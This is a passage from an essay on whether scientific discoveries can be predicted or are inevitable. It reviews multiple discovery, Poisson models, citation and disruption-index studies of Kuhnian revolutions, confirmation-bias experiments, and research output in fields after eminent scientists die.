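The share of expected discoveries also depends on some close decisions. In three of the cases that Schindler counted as surprising, a relevant theory existed but the experimenters had not used it. In 1967 James Bjorken predicted the pattern that gave physicists their first strong evidence for quarks, but the team that saw it in 1968 consulted him only afterwards. Physicists had developed the big bang theory in the 1940s, long before Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson came across radiation left over from the early universe in 1965. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found the first planet around another Sun-like star in 1995, and other astronomers doubted it for years because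 it was as big as Jupiter and far too close to its star. Schindler's decisions suit his question of how the discoverers came to their results. A forecaster cares more about whether a prediction was available to anyone. If all three cases counted as expected, the share would rise to 17 of 33, or 52 per cent.

The near-perfect match between his classes and the Nobel descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks, because he consulted the same documents to decide the difficult cases. The finding about revolutions is more informative. Kuhn thought that expected discoveries belonged to normal science, yet the Nobel documents describe half of them as revolutionary. They describe surprising discoveries that way more often, but the groups are small. If the writers had been equally likely to call either kind revolutionary, a difference at least this large in Kuhn's favour would still arise about 15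 per cent of the time.

Expected discoveries were observed a median of 38 years after they were predicted. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle in 2012. A physicist in the 1970s could have correctly predicted what they would find, but the date depended on when governments would pay for a large enough accelerator. Schindler suggests that the Nobel committee may favour predictions that were especially hard to test, in which case the median for predictions in general would be shorter.

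Explanations of surprising observations usually came much faster, six of them in the same year as the observation. Superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, was an exception that took 46 years to explain. But the median is short partly because the committee has nearly always waited until physicists understood a phenomenon before awarding a prize for it. The only exception among the 33 was the 1987 prize for materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. The sample therefore includes almost no unexplained observations.

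A surprise can also make later discoveries easier to foresee. In 1964 James Cronin and Val Fitch found that certain particle decays break a symmetry between matter and antimatter that physicists had thought exact. In 1973 Makoto Kobayashi and Toshihide Maskawa explained this by proposing a third pair of quarks beyond the two that theorists already accepted. Experimenters found the predicted quarks in 1977 and 1995, and in 2001 they confirmed the theory's prediction that the symmetry is also broken in the decays of another family of particles.

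The sample is also limited to physics, whose theories yield unusually exact predictions, so the share of expected discoveries may well be lower in medicine or biology. The Nobel documents were written after the event, when it is easy to make a discovery look more inevitable or more dramatic than it seemed at the time. Most important for a forecaster, prizes go only to predictions that came true. Le Verrier's planet Vulcan, which does not exist, could never have appeared in such a list. The figure of 42 per cent therefore measures how many celebrated discoveries somebody had predicted, not how many predictions succeed.

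### Discoveries made more than once

A discovery can be nearly inevitable even if it is hard to foresee. By 1895 physicists in many laboratories were unknowingly producing X-rays with cathode-ray tubes. If Röntgen had missed the glow that led him to discover them, somebody else would probably have noticed it before long.

Sociologists have argued that most discoveries are inevitable, and their main evidence is multiple discovery, when two or more people make the same discovery independently. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary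 knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He noted with some pleasure that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, put forward by writers including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein.

Merton had gone further in a paper of 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation", since all discoveries are "in principle multiples". One of his reasons was that Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished and other scientists later rediscovered them. Another, as the historian John Hedley Brooke describes it, was that scientists worry so much about priority. If they fear that someone is close behind them, a discovery made once may be one that others would have made if it had not already been published.

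The Cavendish case is good evidence that some discoveries would happen without their discoverers. Anxiety about priority is weaker evidence, since it shows only what scientists believe about their rivals. If a discovery made only once can always be counted as a multiple that was prevented, hardly any observation could refute the hypothesis that all discoveries are potential multiples, which Merton himself called "apparently incorrigible".

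In a 1959 essay, Kuhn examined why so many people discovered the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but is never lost, at about the same time. Between 1842 and 1847 Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz each announced a version of it, and Kuhn named eight other people who had reached some part of it. He pointed to three influences they shared in varying degrees. Experimenters had recently found many ways to turn heat, motion, electricity and chemical action into one another. Engineers were measuring how much work engines did. Many German scientists also believed, on philosophical grounds, that a single force lay behind all natural phenomena.

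But Kuhn denied that the twelve had all discovered the same thing. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, quotes Kuhn's conclusion that we see the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others soon built the theory. The twelve seem to have made the same discovery mainly to someone who already knows that theory. A historian who describes a discovery more loosely will find more people who made it. An observer in 1840 might reasonably have expected someone to connect heat, work and electricity, without being able to say what form the connection would take.

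Mathematicians can compare duplicate discoveries more exactly, because two people either proved the same theorem or did not. Whitty's most striking example is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for adding up powers of whole numbers. They appeared in posthumous books by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. Mathematicians who looked into possible contacts between the two countries concluded that the discoveries were independent and that no general trend in science had made them inevitable.

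Other mathematical multiples had an obvious common cause. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving how the prime numbers thin out as numbers get larger, and in 1896 two mathematicians independently completed the proof. Whitty thinks Riemann's paper made this inevitable. He also suggests that duplicates become less likely when a proof needs elaborate techniques that few people have mastered, because those people tend to know each other and coordinate their work.

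### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered an explanation of multiples that does not assume that any discovery is inevitable. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men, each picking an apple at random from a tree with a thousand apples. Some men reach for the same apple, and some apples stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed the idea in the 1970s.

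The chance that all thousand men miss a particular apple is (1 − 1/1000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. More generally, if scientists make each possible discovery μ times on average, at random and independently of each other, the probability that they make a given discovery exactly k times is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for rare, independent events. With μ = 1, scientists miss 37 per cent of the possible discoveries, make 37 per cent once and make 26 per cent twice or more. For 1,000 possible discoveries, that gives 264 multiples, which happens to be the number in Merton's collection, so the two are easy to compare.

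| Number of discoverers | Expected by chance, out of 1,000 | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The model agrees closely with the data for up to four discoverers, although it includes nothing about ripe problems or the spirit of the age. It also implies that scientists miss more than a third of what they could have found. A long list of multiple discoveries therefore does not prove that discoveries are inevitable, since we would expect such a list even if many possible discoveries were never made.

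Even with a much lower rate of success, scientists would make many discoveries more than once. If they made each possible discovery only 0.1 times on average, they would miss about 90 per cent of them and make fewer than 1 in 200 more than once. With 32,000 possible discoveries, they would miss some 29,000 but still produce about 150 multiples, as many as Ogburn and Thomas collected.

Merton's followers can reply that the average is not fixed, which the model also permits. When a problem is ripe and many people are working on it, μ might be 5, and scientists would then miss fewer than 1 per cent of such discoveries. When Simonton simulated scientists who learned of each other's successes and failures, he found that different assumptions gave the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. To find out how inevitable discoveries are, we therefore need evidence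 about those that scientists made once or not at all.

### Recent counts

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared the chance model with four collections of multiples: Merton's 264, Simonton's 1,434, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. To find the 624, they looked for heavily cited papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel. In all four collections, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than the Poisson distribution predicts, as the last row of Merton's figures also suggests.

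Li and colleagues nevertheless agree with Merton on inevitability, arguing that breakthroughs arise from their historical context and not from isolated genius. Their data do not establish this. An excess of crowded discoveries suggests that some problems attract far more successful work than others, and this unevenness leaves more discoveries unmade. Suppose the average is still 1, but half of the possible discoveries have a μ of 1.9 and half a μ of 0.1. Multiples become slightly more common, at 29 per cent, but the share of discoveries that scientists miss rises from 37 to 53 per cent.

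Their citation method can also count false doubles and miss real ones. They count Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent double of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows how the index behind the method can miss a double. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index treats later authors who cite both as building on the earlier paper.

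Surveys and complete records are more informative, because they include discoveries that only one person or team made. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Clancy estimates the risk of being beaten on any single project at about 2.5 per cent. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the protein database, where teams deposit their structures before publication, and found that more than one team had been working on 2.9 per cent of proteins. Only about 0.02 per cent of American patents were involved in disputes over who had invented something first.

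Clancy uses such figures to estimate roughly how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody does so within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). The estimate assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but that chance may well rise as the surrounding knowledge grows.

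The work of separated groups of scientists also diverges more than Merton's argument would suggest. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and paper titles on the two sides became less alike each year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on problems like one he had been unable to solve for twenty years.

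Important discoveries seem to be duplicated much more often than ordinary ones. Protein structures that several teams solved averaged 26 citations in the next five years, against 17 for the rest. Michaël Bikard, who identifies pairs of "twin" papers by how often other authors cite them together, told INSEAD Knowledge that three simultaneous discoveries in his data had won Nobel Prizes. If an important discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being made each year, the chance that it waits more than twenty years is 12 per cent.

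Scientists can choose a problem for its importance only if they recognise that importance beforehand. Hill and Stein used facts available before anyone started work, such as whether a protein occurs in humans, to predict how many citations each protein structure would attract. They found that more teams worked on the promising structures. A forecaster could use the same facts, or count the teams, to judge which structures somebody would soon solve. Discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards don't draw many teams for her to count, and Clancy thinks these are the most likely to be delayed by decades if the first person gives up.

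## Tests on publications, citations and concept networks

Kuhn suggested in 1962 that historians could recognise a revolution by a shift in the literature that scientists cite. Researchers can now search millions of papers for such shifts by computer, which gives them less freedom than a historian to pick episodes that suit a theory. But databases don't record paradigms or hard cores, so researchers first have to choose something countable to stand for them.

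### Concepts from an encyclopedia

In *The network structure of scientific revolutions*, Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2020) made such choices for Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend at once. They built 28 networks from a copy of the English-language Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, each covering one subject, such as biophysics or earth science. Every article is a point in its network, and a line joins two articles if the introduction of one links to the other. They dated each article by the earliest year in its introduction or history section. If they found no year there, they usually used the year after the latest date among the articles it links to. They then added the articles in order of date to trace how each network grew.

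They took clustering as a sign of Kuhn's puzzle-solving within a paradigm. They measured it by how often two articles that connect to the same third article also connect to each other, and by how strongly the network divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them. For Lakatos, they measured whether a network has a core of articles densely linked to one another, with the rest loosely attached. Feyerabend denied that discovery follows any one pattern, so they represented his view by moving one end of every link to a randomly chosen article.

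The real networks were more clustered than the rewired ones, with more clearly divided groups and stronger cores. This is a weak test of Feyerabend, because he never claimed that ideas are connected at random. Editors link articles on related topics, so an encyclopedia of football would probably give the same result.

If a programme grows outwards from its hard core, the core articles should be older than the peripheral articles linked to them. Ju and colleagues found no consistent order within single subjects. When they pooled all the subjects, core articles were older on average, but many were younger than their neighbours. They concluded that programmes grow from a soft core that later discoveries keep changing. However, how densely an article is linked doesn't measure whether scientists refuse to give up its claims. Many eighteenth-century chemists refused to give up phlogiston, for example,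 but it is not central to today's chemistry.

They also measured how quickly scientists fill gaps in knowledge. Suppose that articles on heat, work, electricity and chemical reactions each link to the next in a ring, and that no article connects all four. The ring encloses a gap, and a later article on energy that links to all four closes it. Among gaps that eventually closed, those in the real networks closed sooner than those in the rewired networks or in a simulation where new concepts arise through random changes to the wording of old ones. At the age where the difference was greatest, the share already closed was 24 percentage points higher than in the rewired networks and 20 points higher than in the simulation. The real networks also had fewer gaps still open than the rewired networks, but not fewer than the simulated ones. The finding fits Kuhn's picture of normal science if scientists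 at the time knew about the gaps, but we cannot learn whether they did from the links in a modern encyclopedia.

To look for revolutions, Ju and colleagues recalculated the groups for each year and counted how many articles had changed group. The average subject changed little at first, then moderately for a long period, then sharply in a short burst, followed by a long calm that continues today. Even the burst rearranged existing groups without producing wholly new ones, so the team described the pattern as Lakatos's kind of gradual modification rather than abrupt Kuhnian shifts.

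The four periods are partly a product of the method, because the researchers fixed the number of break points at three for every subject. When they let a program choose the number, it chose three for only half of the 28 networks. The networks also only gain articles, so they can't show old ideas being discarded, which is part of a Kuhnian revolution.

The most serious weakness is hindsight. The editors of 2019 knew which theories had won and explained old concepts in the terms of those theories. The network for 1775 includes oxygen as chemists understand it now, linked to whatever a modern reader needs to know, and not the "air with less phlogiston" that Priestley thought he had. A network that erases the differences between old and new meanings is bound to show little incommensurability. Ju and colleagues accept that a single copy may hide how concepts have changed. A better test would use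 encyclopedias or textbooks from each period.

The same problem affects their finding that articles which open or close gaps are more likely to have won Nobel Prizes. They identified the winners from the links in Wikipedia's lists of laureates, so the article "Radiation" counts as a winner because the entry for Marie Curie links to it. Prizes also attract editors, who add text and links. The researchers did not test whether an article's position could have predicted which work would win.

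### The expanding universe and the moving continents

Reference lists are less affected by hindsight because authors compiled them at the time. *How accurately does Thomas Kuhn's model of paradigm change describe the transition* (Marx and Bornmann, 2010) combines a history of cosmology with an analysis of citations. Marx and Bornmann linked many people, publications and dates to the shift from a static universe to the big bang, and concluded that it was slow and piecemeal, with no single short revolution.

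Kragh (2012), in *Cosmology and Science Education*, objects that they treated two separate changes as one. Cosmologists gave up the static universe in the early 1930s, for reasons unrelated to a big bang. In the mid-1960s they gave up the steady-state theory, according to which the universe expands but always looks much the same, in favour of a hot big bang. He adds that a process lasting from 1917 to 1965 cannot reasonably count as a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense. Kragh does find beliefs that worked rather like paradigms, such as the assumption before about 1910 that all the stars belong to the Milky Way, but he finds no radical incommensurability between successive stages.

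His own examples show that citation and publication counts can mislead badly. Edwin Hubble's 1929 paper relating the distances of galaxies to the redshift of their light is now one of the most famous in astronomy, but it received only three citations in its first two years. The number of cosmology papers grew dramatically in the 1960s, but this is not by itself evidence of a revolution, because physics as a whole grew faster. Cosmology's share of physics papers fell from 0.4 per cent in 1950 to slightly less than 0.3 per cent in 1970.

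Marx (2011), in *Bibliometrics in the History and Philosophy of Science*, tries to correct for this growth by multiplying early citation counts. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity had received 37 citations by 1915. In modern terms that is about 555 if the multiplier comes from physics in general, and 2,960 if it comes from the *Astrophysical Journal*. Comparing the impact of ideas from different periods therefore involves a good deal of guesswork.

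Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s, after Vine, Matthews and Morley had explained the magnetic bands on the ocean floor. Marx mapped 113 citations among 52 key papers, the earliest from 1883. He found forerunners, then evidence without a convincing mechanism, then ambiguous results from magnetism in rocks, and finally the idea of a spreading sea floor and its confirmation. He saw several decisive steps and a final breakthrough, "but no real Kuhnian revolution".

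The continuity is partly a result of how the papers were chosen. *The emergence of plate tectonics and the Kuhnian model of paradigm shift* (Marx and Bornmann, 2013) takes them from later reviews of the subject. Reviewers of a successful theory pick out its ancestors, so the papers will tend to form a continuous line whether or not most geologists were paying attention at the time. In any case, Kuhn didn't require that a new idea appear suddenly. Half a century passed between Wegener's proposal and its acceptance, but most geologists accepted it within a few years once the evidence from the sea floor was in. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends on whether we count from the proposal or from the evidence.

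Marx and Bornmann explain the delay by a principle they set out in *The Anna Karenina principle* (Bornmann and Marx, 2011). Tolstoy's novel opens with the remark that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, a new theory must meet several conditions to succeed, such as confirmation by independent methods, and can fail by missing any one of them. Continental drift, for example, lacked a mechanism. The principle is sensible, but Bornmann and Marx leave it to later research to identify the full set of conditions. Until the full set is known, a forecaster can't tell which of today's neglected theories lack only one condition.

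A field can also change its vocabulary almost completely without having a revolution in Kuhn's sense. Lietz (2016), in *Scale-Free Identity*, analysed 25,760 articles on social networks from 1916 to 2012. Sociologists had written about positions, roles, hierarchy and centrality before physicists entered the subject in about 1998 with new mathematical models. Researchers in the new mainstream forgot positions and roles, and the physicists reinvented hierarchy and centrality. Lietz calls this a breakthrough rather than a revolution because the field had no settled normal science to overturn until 2002. He applies Kuhn's definition correctly, but under that definition researchers must decide which fields had a paradigm before they can count revolutions.

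### Changes in scientific language

Kuhn thought that scientists change the meaning of their words during a revolution, and citations don't record what an author meant. In *A Semantic Geometry for Uncovering Paradigm Dynamics via Scientific Publications* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the texts of 668,979 astronomy papers with those of their references and of the papers that cite them. They used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers with similar content get similar lists. For each paper, they averaged the lists of its references and, separately, the lists of the later papers that cite it.

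They called a paper exploratory if its references and its citers resemble each other less than either resembles the paper, which suggests that the paper led others from one way of writing about a subject to another. They called it consolidating if its references and citers resemble each other more than either resembles the paper, and balanced if it falls in between. The last column of the table uses the disruption index, which is positive when later authors tend to cite a paper without its references.

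| Type of paper | Share of papers | Share with positive disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.8% | 42.3% |
| Balanced | 7.2% | 33.1% |
| Consolidating | 92.0% | 14.6% |

This supports Kuhn's claim that nearly all research is normal science less strongly than it looks, because the method favours the consolidating type. Averaging many papers removes their individual peculiarities, so two averages from the same field will usually be closer to each other than either is to a single paper. Most papers might therefore count as consolidating even in a field with no paradigm. The researchers obtained similar results when they replaced each average with the most central paper in the group, but this answers only part of the objection, since a central paper has fewer peculiarities than most.

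The comparisons between papers are more reliable than the overall share. Large teams wrote fewer exploratory papers than small ones, and consolidating papers received more citations. Liu and colleagues think that readers find a paper easier to use when it shares their terms and methods. A paper's references and the papers that later cited it grew more alike until about 2005 and less alike afterwards. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a field first forming a common language and then splitting into specialties, which matches Kuhn's later comparison of revolutions with the formation of species.

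They describe these shifts as belonging to "micro-paradigms" within subfields, not to astronomy as a whole. Kuhn allowed that a revolution might involve only a small group. If such groups undergo sudden changes at different times, the total for the whole field will rise or fall smoothly. A smooth curve for all of cosmology or chemistry is therefore compatible with both Kuhn's view and that of Toulmin, who thought that supposed revolutions were only many small changes. To test between them, a researcher would have to identify the small communities first and then look for jumps in each.

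A forecaster can't use the classification when a paper appears, because it depends on papers that others have yet to write. Liu and colleagues also left out papers with fewer than five citations, and so probably some that readers will recognise only later. One sign that a paper will be exploratory, an unusual combination of journals in its reference list, is available on the day of publication. Of the papers with unusual combinations, 0.9 per cent turned out to be exploratory, compared with 0.6 per cent of the rest, so predicting that such papers will be exploratory is better than chance but still wrong more than 99 times in 100.

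### The disruption index

Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced the disruption index in 2017 to measure whether a paper replaces earlier work or builds on it. If later authors cite a new paper and stop citing the papers it relied on, the new paper has displaced them. If they cite both, it has added to them. The index is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ),

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references.

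Suppose twelve later papers cite a new paper, at least one of its references, or both. Six cite the new paper but none of its references, two cite both, and four cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2)/12, or about 0.33. If the first two counts were swapped, D would be about −0.33. The index runs from −1 to 1.

In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk calculated the disruption index for 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, using the citations each received in its first five years. Between 1945 and 2010, the average for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. They attributed the decline partly to scientists relying on a narrower range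 of earlier work. Many readers took it as evidence that scientific revolutions were becoming rarer.

Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that the decline mostly reflects a falling share of papers whose reference lists are missing from the database. Such gaps are common for older papers. If the database had lost the references of the paper in the example, no paper could be counted as citing them. Eight papers would still cite the new paper, so D would be 8/8, the highest possible score. Holst and colleagues also argued that a fault in plotting software had hidden these records from the original authors.

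A missing-data effect of this kind can be very large. If papers with complete records scored zero and papers with missing references scored one, the average score would equal the share of records with missing references. If that share fell from 30 per cent for 1945 to 3 per cent for 2010, the average would fall by 90 per cent, from 0.30 to 0.03, even if scientists worked in the same way throughout.

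Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains when they leave out papers without references, and that it also appears in the statistical model that Holst and colleagues had designed to correct for such papers. They added that their critics had used a database with nearly three times as many of these records as their own. The reply makes it hard to believe that the whole decline is an error. But in millions of papers even a tiny decline is statistically significant, so the dispute is now mainly about how large the decline is, and it was still unresolved in 2026. The original figures of more than 90 per cent are not a reliable measure of how much science has changed.

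Longer reference lists are another problem. An author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both a new paper and something it relied on, which lowers the index even if she thinks the new paper has replaced the old ones. Liu and colleagues still used the index in 2026 to check their categories, but only for papers with at least ten references, which excludes the records that Holst and colleagues criticized.

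### Large fields and lasting favourites

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, its most-cited papers received a larger share of the citations, and the list of most-cited papers changed less from one year to the next. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1 per cent of papers received 1.5 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7 per cent when it published about 100,000.

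Chu and Evans think there is too much for anyone to read. Reviewers and readers place a new paper by relating it to work that everyone knows, so papers that fit the familiar categories do better. New ideas also arrive so fast that few hold people's attention long enough to build a following. If this is right, paying for more papers may slow the replacement of old ideas. The objection of Holst and colleagues weakens the finding about favourites much less, since that finding depends on which papers authors cite, not on the reference lists of the cited papers.

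These lasting favourites are not necessarily Kuhnian paradigms, because many highly cited papers contain no theory. Marx gives the example of a 1951 paper by Oliver Lowry and colleagues on how to measure protein, which has about 300,000 citations. Biologists could overturn their theories and go on measuring protein in the same way. Also, 100,000 papers a year do not come from a single community of the kind Kuhn described. Whether eminent scientists keep newcomers out is a separate question, better tested by what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies.

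### What a citation leaves out

These studies test Kuhn better than Popper or Lakatos, because he made claims about what communities read, cite and mean by their words. Popper's account depends on whether a theory survived an attempt to refute it, and a reference list doesn't show whether an author tested a theory, accepted it or merely mentioned it. The disruption index may even count refutations as consolidating, because authors who cite a paper that refuted a famous result often cite the famous result too, which lowers the refuting paper's index.

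Lakatos's two conditions depend on whether each change to a programme led to a new prediction, and whether that prediction came true. Links between encyclopedia articles and citations between papers don't record this. Someone would have to read the papers, as in *Scrutinizing Science*, or train a program to extract predictions and outcomes from the text.

### Patterns and later data

All these researchers found their patterns in past records. A forecaster needs to know whether a pattern found in the years up to, say, 2000 also held afterwards. Ju and colleagues checked that their results held when they moved the dates by a year in either direction, which guards against small dating errors but does not test the results on new data. They could now compare their networks with a later copy of Wikipedia to see whether scientists have filled the gaps that existed in 2019.

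Liu and colleagues estimated the relation between language and citations separately for successive five-year periods. In every period, papers whose references and citers resembled each other received more citations, and the patterns were similar in genetics, epidemiology, mechanical engineering and history. But they fitted the relation anew each time instead of predicting one period from another, and they left the early detection of emerging topics to future work. Chu and Evans's result supports a forecast that next year's most-cited papers in a very large field will be mostly the same as this year's. That is a safe prediction about attention, but it doesn't cover what scientists will discover. Predicting which ideas future papers will combine is harder, and researchers who write programs to do this usually test them on years that were not used to build them.

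In a book published in 1971, the geologist Henry Menard made an early forecast of a paper's citations. He predicted that citations to Harry Hess's "History of Ocean Basins" (1962), one of the papers that proposed a spreading sea floor, would peak in 1968 and then continue at a lower, steady rate. Citation records up to 2019 show a peak close to 1968, but that year had already passed when the book came out. The records do not clearly support his prediction about the years that followed.

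## Experiments and simulations

Psychologists can give people something to discover and record which tests they choose. This lets them observe directly who is trying to refute a theory, which citations don't show. To study whole communities, other researchers have used computer simulations and unplanned events such as deaths.

### The rule behind 2, 4, 6

Wason (1960, *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and after each set he said whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident of it.

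Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Most students first guessed a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every such set also fits Wason's rule, so a student who tried only these would always hear yes. To refute her guess, she had to try a set that broke it but fitted Wason's rule, such as 1, 17, 23. Trying 6, 4, 2 would not help, because both rules exclude it.

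Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. The six had tried eight sets on average, and the others fewer than four. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set the student tried still fitted it in more than half the cases. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that the middle number was the mean of the other two, and then that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gave the third.

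Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs, and that the task called for the attitude Popper had described. But his choice of rule made the students look worse than they were, because their habit of trying cases that fit a guess often works. In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out that this can expose a wrong guess unless the guess is narrower than the true rule, as guesses in Wason's task tended to be. A student who guessed "any three even numbers" might have tried 6, 4, 2 and learned at once that she was wrong. The astronomers who photographed the 1919 eclipse also looked where Einstein's theory predicted an effect, and Popper considered this a severe test.

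### Research in an artificial world

Mynatt and Doherty's *Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (1975), which they published with Ryan Tweney in 1977, describes a task more like research than finding a rule about numbers. Participants explored a small world on a computer screen and tried to work out its laws. After forming a hypothesis, they chose between pairs of settings for their next observations. In one setting they would probably see results that confirmed the hypothesis, and in the other they could test alternatives. Participants tended to choose the first. But when a result plainly contradicted their hypothesis, they rejected the hypothesis, as Popper would have wished.

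The three psychologists then built a more complicated world, and in 1978 they reported that training half of the students to look for refutations had made little difference. The students who made the most progress tended to collect support for a promising idea before trying to refute it. This makes sense in a complicated world, where a first guess is often partly right and a student who drops it after one failed prediction also loses the part that was right.

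Tweney and his colleagues found that telling people to look for refutations did not help them find the rule in Wason's task. But when they described the task as finding two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets, about 60 per cent of participants got the answer right first time. The MED rule was "anything that is not DAX", so people trying to confirm a hypothesis about MED came across cases that refuted their hypothesis about DAX.

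None of this refutes Popper, because he was prescribing how scientists should proceed, and a rule can be good even if people break it. Evidence that people do worse when they follow the rule would count against him, and the 1978 result comes closest to that. Popper partly anticipated this result in his contribution to the 1970 volume on the London debate, where he wrote that science needs some dogmatism because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. The experiments suggest that seeking refutations works better late in an investigation than early, but they don't show when "late" begins. Feyerabend found the same difficulty in Lakatos's advice to shelter young programmes.

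The students worked for a few hours, mostly alone, on problems whose answers the experimenter already knew. Scientists have years of training, and their rivals have good reason to look for the tests they have avoided. Popper relied on this mutual criticism more than on any scientist's willingness to attack his own theory.

### Working scientists

The few studies of professional scientists have had mixed results. In the 1970s, Michael Mahoney and B. G. DeMonbreun gave Wason's task to psychologists and physical scientists, who did no better than a group of Protestant ministers. In Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977), 75 journal reviewers judged manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher on the manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views.

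Mutual criticism can work despite such bias if reviewers disagree with one another, because each will notice faults that another overlooks. It works less well if, as Kuhn thought, nearly everyone in a field accepts the same paradigm.

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar attended the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that more than half of the results had surprised the scientists who obtained them. They usually blamed the method first and reconsidered their theories when the surprises recurred. This was reasonable, given Duhem's point about blame. But the frequency of surprises is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's remark that scientists know nearly everything about a result in advance. If the people running an experiment are wrong half the time, an outsider who forecasts the next result within a framework can't expect to do much better, at least in that field.

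### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth does not triumph by convincing its opponents, but because they "eventually die, and a new generation grows up" with it. Hull and his colleagues found little support for this among Darwin's readers. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) turned to ordinary research and studied what happens to a field when one of its leaders dies.

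They identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61. For each paper these scientists led in their last five years of life, a program used keywords, titles and abstracts to find papers on similar topics. Each such group of papers counted as a small field, giving 3,076 fields.

Azoulay and colleagues matched each dead star's paper with papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations. The senior author of each matched paper was a living star within five years of the same age. For example, they matched a 1998 *Science* paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, with ten others, including one on the hepatitis C virus. In total, they had 31,142 comparison fields. They compared the change in each field after the star's death with the change in its matched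 fields over the same years. The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

After a death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by about 21 per cent relative to the comparison fields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. These figures exclude the star's own papers. The rise continued for years, and after five years it fully offset the co-authors' decline. It was largest for papers that ended up among the most-cited 1 per cent, which increased by about 38 per cent, and papers in the bottom quarter did not increase.

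Most of the additional authors were established scientists who had published little or nothing in the field, rather than beginners or the star's competitors. They worked on the field's central topics, drew on more recent literature, and often did not cite the star. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a government grant panel, and only three had edited journals, so the stars can't have kept many people out by those means. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The growth was indeed concentrated in fields whose star had been especially highly cited. It was also weaker where the star's former collaborators still sat on grant panels, though some of these comparisons were imprecise.

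The findings support Planck's suspicion that eminent people can delay new ideas, but not his account of how they do it. Azoulay and colleagues measured who published, not who changed their minds. The newcomers were not a new generation, and their papers did not generally overturn earlier work. They may also have left other fields to enter these, so the 8.6 per cent figure may overstate the gain to science as a whole. After a leader's death, a forecaster can expect more work by outsiders and more references to literature that the field has not been citing, but she won't know which ideas the outsiders will bring.

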